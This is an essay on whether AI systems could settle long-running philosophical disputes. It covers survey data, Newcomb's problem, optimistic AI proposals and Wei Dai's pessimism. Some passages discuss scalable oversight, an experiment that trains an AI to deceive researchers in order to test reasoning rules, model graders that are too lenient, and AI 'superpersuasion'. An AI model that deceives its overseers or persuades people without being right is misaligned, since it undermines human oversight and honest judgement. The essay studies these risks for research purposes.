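# Prospects for AI systems to break philosophical stalemates

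## What a philosophical stalemate is and what would count as breaking it

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people have free will, how the mind relates to the body, and whether anything makes an action wrong apart from people's opinion of it. Many of these questions are philosophical stalemates, meaning that informed experts remain split even though each camp knows the other's arguments and has published replies to them. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can write philosophical argument on request, have led people to ask whether AI systems could help end some of these disputes. To judge whether they could, it helps to know how deep the disagreements run and what would distinguish a real resolution from a change of fashion.

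### How divided philosophers are

The best evidence comes from the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. The 2009 survey had 30 questions and 931 respondents from 99 departments. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers expanded the list to 100 questions and invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. The survey was completed by 1,785 people (23%), who each received the 40 main questions and a random selection of the 60 more specialised ones. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, endorse several, or reply that the question was unclear or had no true answer.

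In the free will debate, compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes fix everything they do. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, hold that people are free and that earlier causes therefore don't fix everything they do. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Physicalists think the mind is wholly physical. In ethics, consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character the acts express.

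| Question | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11% | compatibilism 59.1% to 62.8% |
| God | atheism 67%, theism 19% | atheism 72.8% to 74.2% |
| Moral facts | realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | realism 56.4% to 59.9% |
| Mind | physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% | physicalism 56.5% to 57.4% |
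| Ethical theory | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | virtue ethics 18.2% both times, deontology 25.9% to 22.5%, consequentialism 23.6% to 21.3% |

The two columns of figures are not directly comparable, because the right-hand one covers a narrower group of departments, counts only people who chose a single answer, and includes those who skipped the question when calculating percentages. On its own, the right-hand column shows very little change, with no view gaining or losing as much as four points in eleven years. People who answered both surveys also mostly kept their views. One of their larger shifts was on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Support for diverting it fell from 75% to 67%.

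Disagreement at one moment is weak evidence of failure, since any active field has open questions. Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* therefore proposes measuring progress by collective convergence to the truth. Agreement at a given date can be scored with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among respondents and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Convergence on an answer is a rise in agreement on it between two dates, and it is convergence to the truth only if the answer is true. Chalmers argues that there has been much less of this convergence on the big questions of philosophy than on those of the hard sciences, which he takes to be mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

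Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers relies on a rougher comparison between mathematics and philosophy. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. Chalmers allows that there has been some movement, for instance towards atheism, though a theist would count that as regress. He guesses that, if the movement went the right way, 10–20% more philosophers may have held true views on the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809.

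One objection to this comparison is that philosophy keeps only the unsettled questions. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew out of philosophy and became separate fields once they had methods that could settle their questions. Chalmers grants part of this. But psychology became a separate field without solving the mind–body problem, and the objection doesn't explain why that problem in particular remained in philosophy. Daniel Stoljar, another philosopher, objects instead that past generations did settle several of their big questions, and that philosophers then gave the old names to new questions, so "the mind–body problem" has meant several different problems.

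Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, go further and deny that wide disagreement among experts rules out progress. They argue that a field can advance even while its members grow further apart, though disagreement can leave them unable to tell which developments were advances. Keren (2023), in *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy*, rejects Chalmers's measure, arguing that philosophy aims at understanding problems. That measure is still the natural one for asking whether AI could break a stalemate, provided that we consider both agreement and truth.

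### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a stalemate simple enough to describe in full. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being that predicts people's choices sets two boxes in front of you. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being has already made its prediction. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time, both for people who take only the opaque box and for people who take both.

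| | It predicted one box | It predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one box multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The gap is very large, and the predictor doesn't have to be near-perfect for taking one box to have the higher expected value. With these sums of money, it only has to be more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than a coin flip.

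The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already there or already absent, and nothing you do now can change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes leaves you exactly $1,000 better off, so decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one. Comparing expected values gives the same result. If *q* is the probability that the million is in the box, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, whatever *q* is.

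The two sides disagree about which probability to use, though neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The first calculation, which follows evidential decision theory, uses the probability of finding the million *given* that you choose one box, and so treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. The second, which follows causal decision theory, holds *q* fixed because your choice does not cause the box's contents. Both camps know that dominance reasoning can go wrong. A student who argues that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would be better off not having studied, overlooks that studying affects whether she passes. One-boxers think Newcomb's problem is similar enough to her case, because the choice and the contents are correlated. Two-boxers reply that her studying causes her to pass, whereas the choice of boxes causes nothing in the past.

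One-boxers also taunt two-boxers with "Why ain'cha rich?", because people who take one box nearly always get a million. In *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, a visitor named Neutra asks a version of this question to Causey, whose causal reasoning leads to acts that look like self-punishment. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward people for an irrational habit. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have found it empty even if they had left the thousand behind.

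*Two-boxing is irrational* criticises the aim behind that reply. Once you expect to take both boxes, you also expect to leave with about $1,000, and the only aim that still favours your choice is to get more than you would have got by taking one. The article denies that this hypothetical comparison can justify anything. A committed two-boxer will answer that choosing well means comparing what each available act would bring, and at about this point the two sides have no shared premises left to argue from.

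The survey replies show the division one would expect after half a century of debate. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the official tally, 31% of the 1,071 respondents who gave an answer favoured one box and 39% favoured two. The rest were undecided or rejected the choice, and another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The proportions had hardly changed since 2009. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% (about ten people) favoured one box and 73% (35 people) favoured two.

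Opinion outside the profession leans the other way, towards taking one box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that when Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1973, his readers' letters favoured one box by five to two. Nozick's friends and students had divided almost evenly, and many of them thought the other half were "just being silly".

The specialists' 73% may reflect a better understanding of the problem, but it may also reflect who chooses the field and how the field trains them. Of the philosophers of religion who took a side on God's existence, 78% were theists, against 17% of other philosophers. It would be rash to treat that gap as evidence for God, because believers may be more likely to take up the subject. The survey cannot separate the effect of studying a question from the effect of who chooses to study it.

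### Why knowing every argument does not help

In Chalmers's explanation of stalemates, a *decisive* argument uses only premises and inferences that nearly everyone in the field would find very hard to deny. Mathematicians have axioms of this kind, and experimental scientists have well-replicated observations. Philosophers have a few such premises, but to reach a large conclusion they nearly always need a further premise that opponents can bear to give up. Each side then works backwards from the conclusion it rejects, finds the premise responsible and drops it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxers drop the claim that only the effects of a choice matter, and two-boxers drop the claim that a rational policy should make people rich. Both views become more sophisticated, but the split remains.

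Which premise a person gives up depends partly on what they believed at the start. A common method in philosophy is to test general principles against judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems weaker until the two fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. This method does not guarantee that everyone reaches the same view. In Newcomb's problem, someone who finds it obvious that one should leave with the million will revise the theory of choice to fit that judgement, while someone who finds it obvious that one should not pass up $1,000 will discount the million. People also weigh theoretical virtues differently and have no agreed way to trade one against another. One philosopher will accept a strange verdict about an odd case to keep a principle simple, and another will complicate the principle to avoid the verdict.

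In the sciences, an independent check would eventually show that one of the two sides was wrong. Newcomb's problem shows how little an experiment can do to break a philosophical stalemate. Suppose someone built a good enough predictor and ran the game a thousand times with real money. The one-boxers would end up richer, as both sides already expect, so neither would learn anything about which choice was rational.

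Judgements about cases are a poor substitute for such a check because they can be unstable, even among professionals. In the 2020 survey, the share of respondents who would divert the trolley differed by about twelve percentage points depending on whether they had just answered the footbridge question, about pushing a man off a bridge to save five people.

Nor do most philosophers think that disagreement alone obliges anyone to give way. Of those who answered the survey's question on this, 70% held that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Some epistemologists argue, however, that a person who discovers that an equally competent and well-informed colleague holds the opposite view loses some of her justification for her own. If they are right, well-informed one-boxers and two-boxers should all be less confident in their answers.

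An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and persuasive if it changes minds. In a stalemate, a sound argument may fail to persuade because a premise can be true and still be easy to deny. For this reason, Chalmers warns against concluding that no philosophical argument succeeds in any better sense just because few persuade other philosophers. For example, the correct solution to Newcomb's problem may have been published decades ago without settling the debate. It is just as possible for an argument to persuade an entire profession while resting on a false premise that nobody thought to question.

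### Five ways a split can end

People in a philosophical stalemate can come to agree because someone finds a decisive new argument, exposes a hidden error, shows that the question was confused, or produces new empirical evidence. Any of these breaks the stalemate, because people then agree for a reason that bears on the answer. Herding, in which people adopt a view only because others hold it, does not break the stalemate because it gives them no such reason.

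The standard example of a decisive argument is Edmund Gettier's attack on the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you glance at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief about the time is true, and you have good grounds for it, but most people deny that you know the time. Chalmers also mentions David Lewis's proof that the probability that "if A, then B" is true cannot in general equal the probability of B given A. Both arguments show that a specific theory is false, and Chalmers finds that the arguments nearly everyone accepts are almost always negative in this way. Even Gettier's argument has not persuaded everyone. In 2020, 24% of respondents to the survey's question on the analysis of knowledge still accepted or leaned towards justified true belief.

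Exposing a hidden error can work much faster. Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic using his Basic Law V, which in effect guaranteed a set for every condition that one could state. In 1902 Russell pointed out that the condition "is not a member of itself" produces a contradiction. The set of all sets that meet this condition is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Frege had worked on the system for years, but he accepted at once that it was contradictory because the contradiction followed from premises he already held. The dispute over Newcomb's problem might end this way if someone found that causal or evidential decision theory contradicted itself, though a simple contradiction is unlikely because hostile experts have been searching for decades.

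Some questions dissolve when people notice that they have been using a word in two senses. Chalmers thinks debates about free will and language involve a good deal of this ambiguity, but he has also found that a real disagreement often remains after the clarification. Newcomb's problem is probably an example. "Rational" might describe the best act once the boxes are filled, or the best kind of person to be before the predictor looks. Even if everyone agreed that two-boxing is rational in the first sense and one-boxing in the second, they could still dispute which sense should guide the person standing in front of the boxes.

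Empirical evidence has its clearest effect where a philosophical theory makes claims about the physical world, although even there it does not always lead philosophers to abandon the theory. Presentists hold that only the present exists, which seems to require a single present for the whole universe. But in special relativity, whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion. Many philosophers regard this as close to a refutation. Others have modified presentism to fit the physics, and 18% of those who answered the relevant survey question still accept or lean towards it.

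Herding can produce agreement without any discovery. In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. The distinction was then unpopular for decades. Quine had real arguments, but Chalmers thinks that Quine's position in the profession and his influence on graduate students also contributed. By 2020 about 63% of survey respondents accepted the distinction and 26% rejected it. This reversal shows that a count of opinions at one time establishes little. It doesn't prove that the earlier rejection was herding, since later philosophers may have found good replies to Quine or followed a new fashion.

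Distinguishing herding from other causes of agreement requires evidence about *why* people changed their minds. If an argument persuaded them, they should be able to state it and say which of their former premises they gave up. The change should also appear among people who read the argument without knowing who wrote it or how many others accept it, and it should survive the best reply from the other side. These tests rule out agreement that comes only from following others, but they don't prove that the new view is true, because an argument with a false premise can pass all of them. Ruling out herding could still matter a great deal if a large part of a profession began to consult the same few AI systems.

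### How developers train language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of books, articles, web pages and computer code. To predict philosophical prose well, the model must reproduce the patterns of argument on every published side of a debate. Developers then show it examples of good replies, have people or other models compare alternative replies, and adjust it to produce more of the kind the judges prefer. If a problem has a checkable answer, they can train the model without relying on judges' preferences. The model attempts the problem many times, a program tests whether the final number is correct or the code runs, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes, without rewarding wrong answers that are well written. Developers can repeat this cheaply over an enormous number of problems.

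Most of philosophy has no such test. A program cannot score an essay on Newcomb's problem against the correct answer, so training has to rely on somebody's opinion, and a judge who finds the essay convincing will reward it even if its argument is unsound. Logic is a partial exception. If someone translates an argument into a formal language, software can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true or that the translation is faithful.

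## The case that AI can find answers philosophers would accept

Optimists think that AI systems could find the answers to philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem, though they accept that there is no answer key to check those answers against. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog sets out the optimists' case at length in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with how the world handles advanced AI.

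The essay claims that people could, at least in principle, create AI systems able to work out which answers to important moral questions are correct, and the author puts the odds of this at "maybe 60%". It also claims that AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they never reach them. The 60% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it and no date attached. It covers only whether people could build such a system. The chance that somebody does build one, and that philosophers then accept its answers, can only be lower.

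### Three general reasons for optimism

Most philosophical questions, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, can be worked out without experiments. In a world with millions of capable AI systems, philosophical work could therefore go as fast as the systems could reason, while biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Bentham's Bulldog treats this only as a reason to expect that any progress would be quick. That caution is right, because human philosophers have worked without laboratories since Plato and still disagree. If Chalmers is correct that they lack premises their opponents would find hard to deny, more thinking will help only if it produces such premises.

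People also know many things that they cannot check. They know that stars that have receded beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false traces of a past. The author knows that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. The essay adds two philosophical theories that people can know to be false: logical positivism, on which a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation, and average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and their ability to answer such questions came as a by-product of general intelligence. Developers could aim at that ability more directly, so the author expects AIs to end up with more of it than humans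 have.

The everyday examples are the easiest to accept but the least useful here. We believe distant stars still exist once their light can no longer reach us, because well-tested physics gives no reason for them to stop existing. Observation supports this belief indirectly, but nothing similar supports an answer to Newcomb's problem.

Another of the author's examples is closer to a real stalemate. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" say one third and "halfers" say one half. The author claims to know that one third is right, and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example. But a halfer can claim to know that one half is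 right, and they can't both be right, so feeling sure is poor evidence of having the answer.

The essay answers two objections to its comparison between AIs and humans. The first is that moral facts may consist in what people would value under ideal conditions, which would make human insight into them unsurprising. The essay replies that facts about time or God do not depend on human attitudes in this way, and that if moral facts do, AIs will have an easier job, because they can investigate what people would value. The second objection is that a system that has never felt pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. The essay replies that models pick up human intuitions from human text, and that if some questions do require consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to answer them. That last proposal assumes that someone could tell whether an AI was conscious, which philosophers also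 dispute.

The remaining reason for optimism is that advanced AI would supply an enormous amount of intellectual labour, some of which could go into finding better ways to train AIs in philosophy, including ways nobody has imagined yet. The author admits that no such method may exist, or that designing one may require the ability to answer questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Better models without a special method

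Models will probably improve even without a new method. The author ranks current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students, and expects later versions to outdo the best philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely. Such systems would make sensible advisers, but the author doubts that they would agree on the hard questions, since philosophers disagree on them too.

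Whatever makes a system highly intelligent may also make it good at philosophy. This happened with humans, who can reason about Newcomb's problem even though evolution didn't select them for getting it right. But general reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent. Someone who starts from a mistaken judgement can reach reflective equilibrium by revising everything else to fit it, and a more intelligent reasoner might simply do this more thoroughly. Either outcome seems plausible.

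A little evidence comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which collected 951 critiques of short texts on decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The researchers rated each critique from 0 to 1 and had language models do the same. A model's error was the share of pairs of critiques that it put in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater had placed far apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had 0.146, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, had 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better, as one would expect if philosophical judgement improves with general ability. But some of the improvement may come from recognising style, since critiques written by models were mostly weak and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong.

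### A chain of graders

The author proposes an "escalating ladder" of competence. Human philosophers would write tests for AIs and grade the answers on the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers would adjust the AIs to earn higher grades until they were somewhat better than most philosophers. Each generation of AIs would then grade the next. A conclusion would count against an AI only if it was so plainly wrong that the reasoning must have failed, as with an argument that the Earth is flat.

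For this to work, graders must be able to recognise philosophy that is better than any they could write. The author gives the example of the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work many people can recognise as very good although few could match it. AI safety researchers study a similar problem called "scalable oversight", which means getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two relevant lines of research. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively better ones help train more powerful systems. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a strong model can surpass the weaker one whose labels it learned from. Researchers can test such methods on problems where they know the answer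 and the weaker system doesn't, but philosophy has few problems of that kind.

People seem able to grade reasoning separately from conclusions. Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, with two more rating some of them. After the group discussed the results for seven or eight hours, each person's ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.06 to 0.07. Raters could agree on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an imagined case was, the kind of judgement that sustains philosophical stalemates. The raters were a small circle of collaborators, and a more varied group might agree less.

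AI grading is less reliable. On the same critiques, GPT-5's ratings were about 0.17 from the group's final average, while the human raters had been 0.08 to 0.13 away before any discussion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 misjudged a critique of a text in the dataset that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The text argues that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports a belief. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The human raters gave the critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05. Opus 4 gave it 0.9, nearly full marks, and described the supposed error as a well-known fallacy.

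Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, found that a model's grading errors were mostly lenient. They had models produce counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts such as *friend* and *game*. Five human raters, three of them graduate students in philosophy, accepted an average of 32% of 60 sampled counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human and the model disagreed, the model accepted the counterexample. The humans often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are a rough standard, but noise alone would not produce such a lopsided result. In a chain of graders, where each generation learns from the previous one's grades, shared leniency would be worse than random error because it would be passed on.

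Small errors can add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a standard of good reasoning consists of many separate judgements, and that each generation of AIs permanently loses 5% of the sound ones it inherits. After ten generations, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) remain. The result depends heavily on how the loss rate changes from one generation to the next.

| Sound judgements lost at each step (invented figures) | Left after ten steps |
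|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% |
| 1% every time | 90% |
| 5% at first, halving at each later step | 90% |
| 5% at first, rising by one percentage point at each later step | 37% |

If better philosophers are also better graders, the losses should shrink and the chain could stay reliable, but the losses should grow if each generation's work is harder to judge than the last. Human philosophers could limit the losses by regrading a sample from every generation, though only while they could follow the arguments.

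The Parfit example also leaves out the difference between seeing that an argument is impressive and seeing that it is right. Many readers can tell that Parfit's work is very good without accepting his conclusions. Confirming that a chess move is the best one available takes about as much work as finding it, because a player has to consider the replies, the answers to those replies and so on. Confirming a philosophical argument may be similar, since the argument succeeds only if it survives every good objection.

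More rounds of criticism do not guarantee progress either. Drucker and Mahowald also let models from three companies attack and repair definitions for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as Opus 4.5 rated it, rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. They did not retrain the models between rounds, so this did not test the ladder, which depends on each generation being more capable than the last.

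### Learning from questions with known answers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, suggests first finding out which ways of reasoning work and then applying them to philosophy. He described the idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

Anthropic already trains models with a method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle. Shulman proposes doing the same with principles of good reasoning. One rule might require an AI to state its hypothesis before looking at the data, and another might require it to consider whether it would accept the same argument if the political sides were reversed. Researchers would measure how each rule affected accuracy on questions with knowable answers. They would keep only a small set of simple rules, because a long enough list could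 encode the answers one by one. They would also train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules could prevent deception. They would extend the rules to harder topics only after these steps.

Shulman cites evidence from science that one simple rule can have a large effect. He estimates that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Under a scheme called Registered Reports, journals accept studies for publication before the results are in, and he says these studies replicate about as well as they should.

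Bentham's Bulldog calls a version of this the "Carl plan" and thinks it is arguably the most promising. Developers would build several AIs far more capable than any human, each with a different "epistemic constitution". One AI might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles, and they might weigh simplicity against fit with the data differently. The AIs would compete in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would then put the unverifiable questions to the winner, or to a mixture of the best few.

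Shulman also describes a more demanding test of whether an AI given only the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. This is closer to philosophy than solving equations is, because the AI would have to judge theories without decisive evidence. But he points out that history provides few independent questions of this sort. For example, feedback on an AI's predictions about quantum mechanics would also give it a hint about nuclear weapons.

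When the interviewer asked for a philosophical controversy that AI might resolve, Shulman hesitated to name a current one because any example would offend somebody, so he offered past ones. Defenders of the divine right of kings relied on claims about a divine mandate that did not stand up to consistent philosophical scrutiny. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women did not want to enter it, in which case there was no need to bar them. Unlike Newcomb's problem, these disputes rest on bad logic or false factual claims, and AI could probably help with disputes of that kind.

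### Whether philosophy works like a science

Shulman's proposal depends on good reasoning being much the same in every field. This would be supported by the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science, like mathematics and computer science. In his view, it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and it advances through the gradual work of thousands of researchers. His main method is to take each supposed difference between philosophy and science and argue that it is trivial or misdescribes one of the two. If he is right, whatever automates science should also automate much of philosophy.

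Philosophy lacks the feedback that other sciences have, even if we call it a science, so the conclusion does not follow quite so easily. An AI that rejected quantum mechanics, or decided that 2 + 2 = 5, would soon make predictions that failed, but an AI with a false theory of ethics might never run into such a failure.

Wei Dai, a programmer who has written for years about AI and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it works), raised a related doubt in a public exchange with Shulman. Shulman had written that AI would greatly reduce the resources needed for the self-correcting parts of science and let people apply them to every kind of question, including philosophical ones. He expected such methods, if they could be made to work, to produce strong convergence. Dai replied that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods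 look different, at least on the surface. He found it suspicious that the same AI methods would suit both, and said he would discount Shulman's optimism until he saw a reasonably detailed account.

Dai, who has broader reasons for pessimism, has also pointed out that science has at least a rough formal ideal in Solomonoff induction, but nobody has produced anything comparable for philosophy. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

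A contest cannot rank one set of rules above another if both give the same answers to every question that anyone can check. In Newcomb's problem, for example, two AIs might weigh evidence in the same way but follow different decision theories, one evidential and the other causal. Both would forecast the same winnings for each choice, so they would get the same score. The organisers could instead let the AIs play and rank them by their winnings. The evidential AI would then come first, but two-boxers deny that winnings measure rationality in this game, so the organisers would have settled the dispute in advance by choosing that scoring rule.

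A contest could still favour some general habits of mind that may not suit philosophy. In physics, simple principles have often overturned strong intuitions, such as the intuition that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. The winning AI might therefore distrust intuitions about cases. In ethics, that habit would probably favour consequentialism over theories that try to respect our reaction to pushing a man off a footbridge. A consequentialist could call this a discovery, but a deontologist could answer that the reaction is part of the evidence a moral theory has to fit, and that nothing in physics shows otherwise.

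Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and hopes that superintelligent AIs would have better ones. For instance, people neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture large numbers, and an AI might not share that weakness. Removing known biases would help, but we still would not know which of two seemingly unbiased starting points was correct. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this plan can't assure us of right answers, it is hard to see what could. Even if that is true, it only supports choosing this plan over its rivals and gives us no reason to believe its results.

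Developers could try to repair the contest by adding philosophical questions with widely accepted answers, such as the Gettier case of the stopped clock. Chalmers found, however, that the accepted answers are nearly always that some theory is false, so these questions would test an AI's ability to reject bad theories more than to find good ones. The answers are also already in language models' training data.

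Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offer a small test of whether skill carries over. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each consisting of the same model or close variants with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning had a small effect on how accurately the models graded critiques, improving accuracy in some pairs and reducing it in others. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but the margins of error were larger than either change. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training does not generalise to conceptual questions. However, the two best graders in the study, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3-pro, were both reasoning models. The comparison covers 2025 systems and one style of training, so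 it counts only modestly against Shulman.

### Trusting answers on which different systems agree

Agreement between differently built systems could serve as a further check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs in different ways and trusting them only on the subjects where they converge. In the interview, Shulman compared this with science, where researchers of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived even though their religions' creation stories conflict. If people of every party and country trained AIs to predict the world accurately, he expects that the AIs would all give the same answers, and that this would impress even people who could not follow the details. His example concerns matters of fact, and applying it to philosophy again assumes that the same methods work in both.

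The value of agreement depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and that each of five AIs has a 60% chance of picking the right one. If their errors are independent, the probability that a unanimous verdict is right is

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%.

If all five AIs took their view from the same books, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that they are right stays at 60%. If AIs are usually wrong about questions of this kind, with each having only a 40% chance of being right, unanimity lowers the chance to about 12%. AIs with different rules of reasoning are still not independent if they learned from much the same human writing, and this problem already limits what agreement among existing models can show.

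The AIs may also fail to agree. The Forethought essay allows that an ideal follower of Kant's ethics of duty might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, in which case training for competence could lead AIs to different ethical views. In reply, the essay compares ethics with biology, where anyone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists had fossils, anatomy and later DNA to persuade them, and it's not clear what would play that role in ethics.

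In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in his own name, gives a further reason for doubt, although he expects advanced AIs to become capable of good philosophy more or less by default. He suggests that much of what we would count as good philosophy, especially in ethics, may depend on contingent facts about human beings. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our present moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, yet we may still care that they are extended in our way. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics. AIs raised this way might well give answers that many philosophers accept, but AIs raised differently could agree just as firmly on other answers. Carlsmith adds that humans may also differ about which extensions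 they would endorse.

Even if the AIs agreed and were right, philosophers would still need a reason to accept the answer. The AIs might supply an argument that people could check, as Frege could check Russell's contradiction. If the argument was too long or difficult to check, philosophers would have to rely on the AIs' track record. A good record on similar questions is a real reason to believe an answer, so relying on it need not be herding. But the record would consist almost entirely of questions whose answers can be verified, and a committed two-boxer could reasonably doubt that success at forecasting is relevant to Newcomb's problem.

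## The case that AI would make arguments more persuasive, not more often sound

A two-boxer who distrusts an AI's track record could ask it for an argument instead, and might find the argument convincing. Pessimists worry about this outcome because an AI can learn to convince philosophers without learning to be right. Wei Dai has made the fullest case for this worry, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), and the discussions that followed both essays. A 2026 Forethought interview with Dai covered the same questions, including whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial decisions, and how much to fear "superpersuasion", or AI far more persuasive than any human. Dai says he is uncertain about much of this and thinks the uncertainty is a reason for concern.

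### What makes philosophical reasoning correct

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Philosophers' greatest successes came from finding one, as when they worked out how science should proceed and left the individual scientific problems to scientists. Dai would like to work out how philosophy itself should proceed, and to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as people understand reasoning in mathematics and science. Nobody has managed this yet, so developers who want to build a good AI philosopher have no specification to follow, and readers have no independent standard for judging its work.

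A proof settles a dispute in mathematics, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing mistakes, but there may be no number of rounds that would settle every question in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change what it has already printed. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and leaves the correct answer on its tape, but nobody reading the tape can tell whether another change is coming. Philosophers' long rejection of the distinction that Quine attacked, and their later return to it, followed much the same pattern. If the comparison is right, a very persuasive AI could do harm by ending a debate while philosophers held the wrong answer.

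One attempt to specify the missing method is AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which identifies philosophical reasoning with the mental procedures that let people divide a subject into valid concepts, and proposes to start by formalising those procedures. This is a plausible account of how the sciences split off from philosophy, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which concepts are valid. Evidential and causal decision theorists, for example, divide up Newcomb's problem differently and disagree about which division is right.

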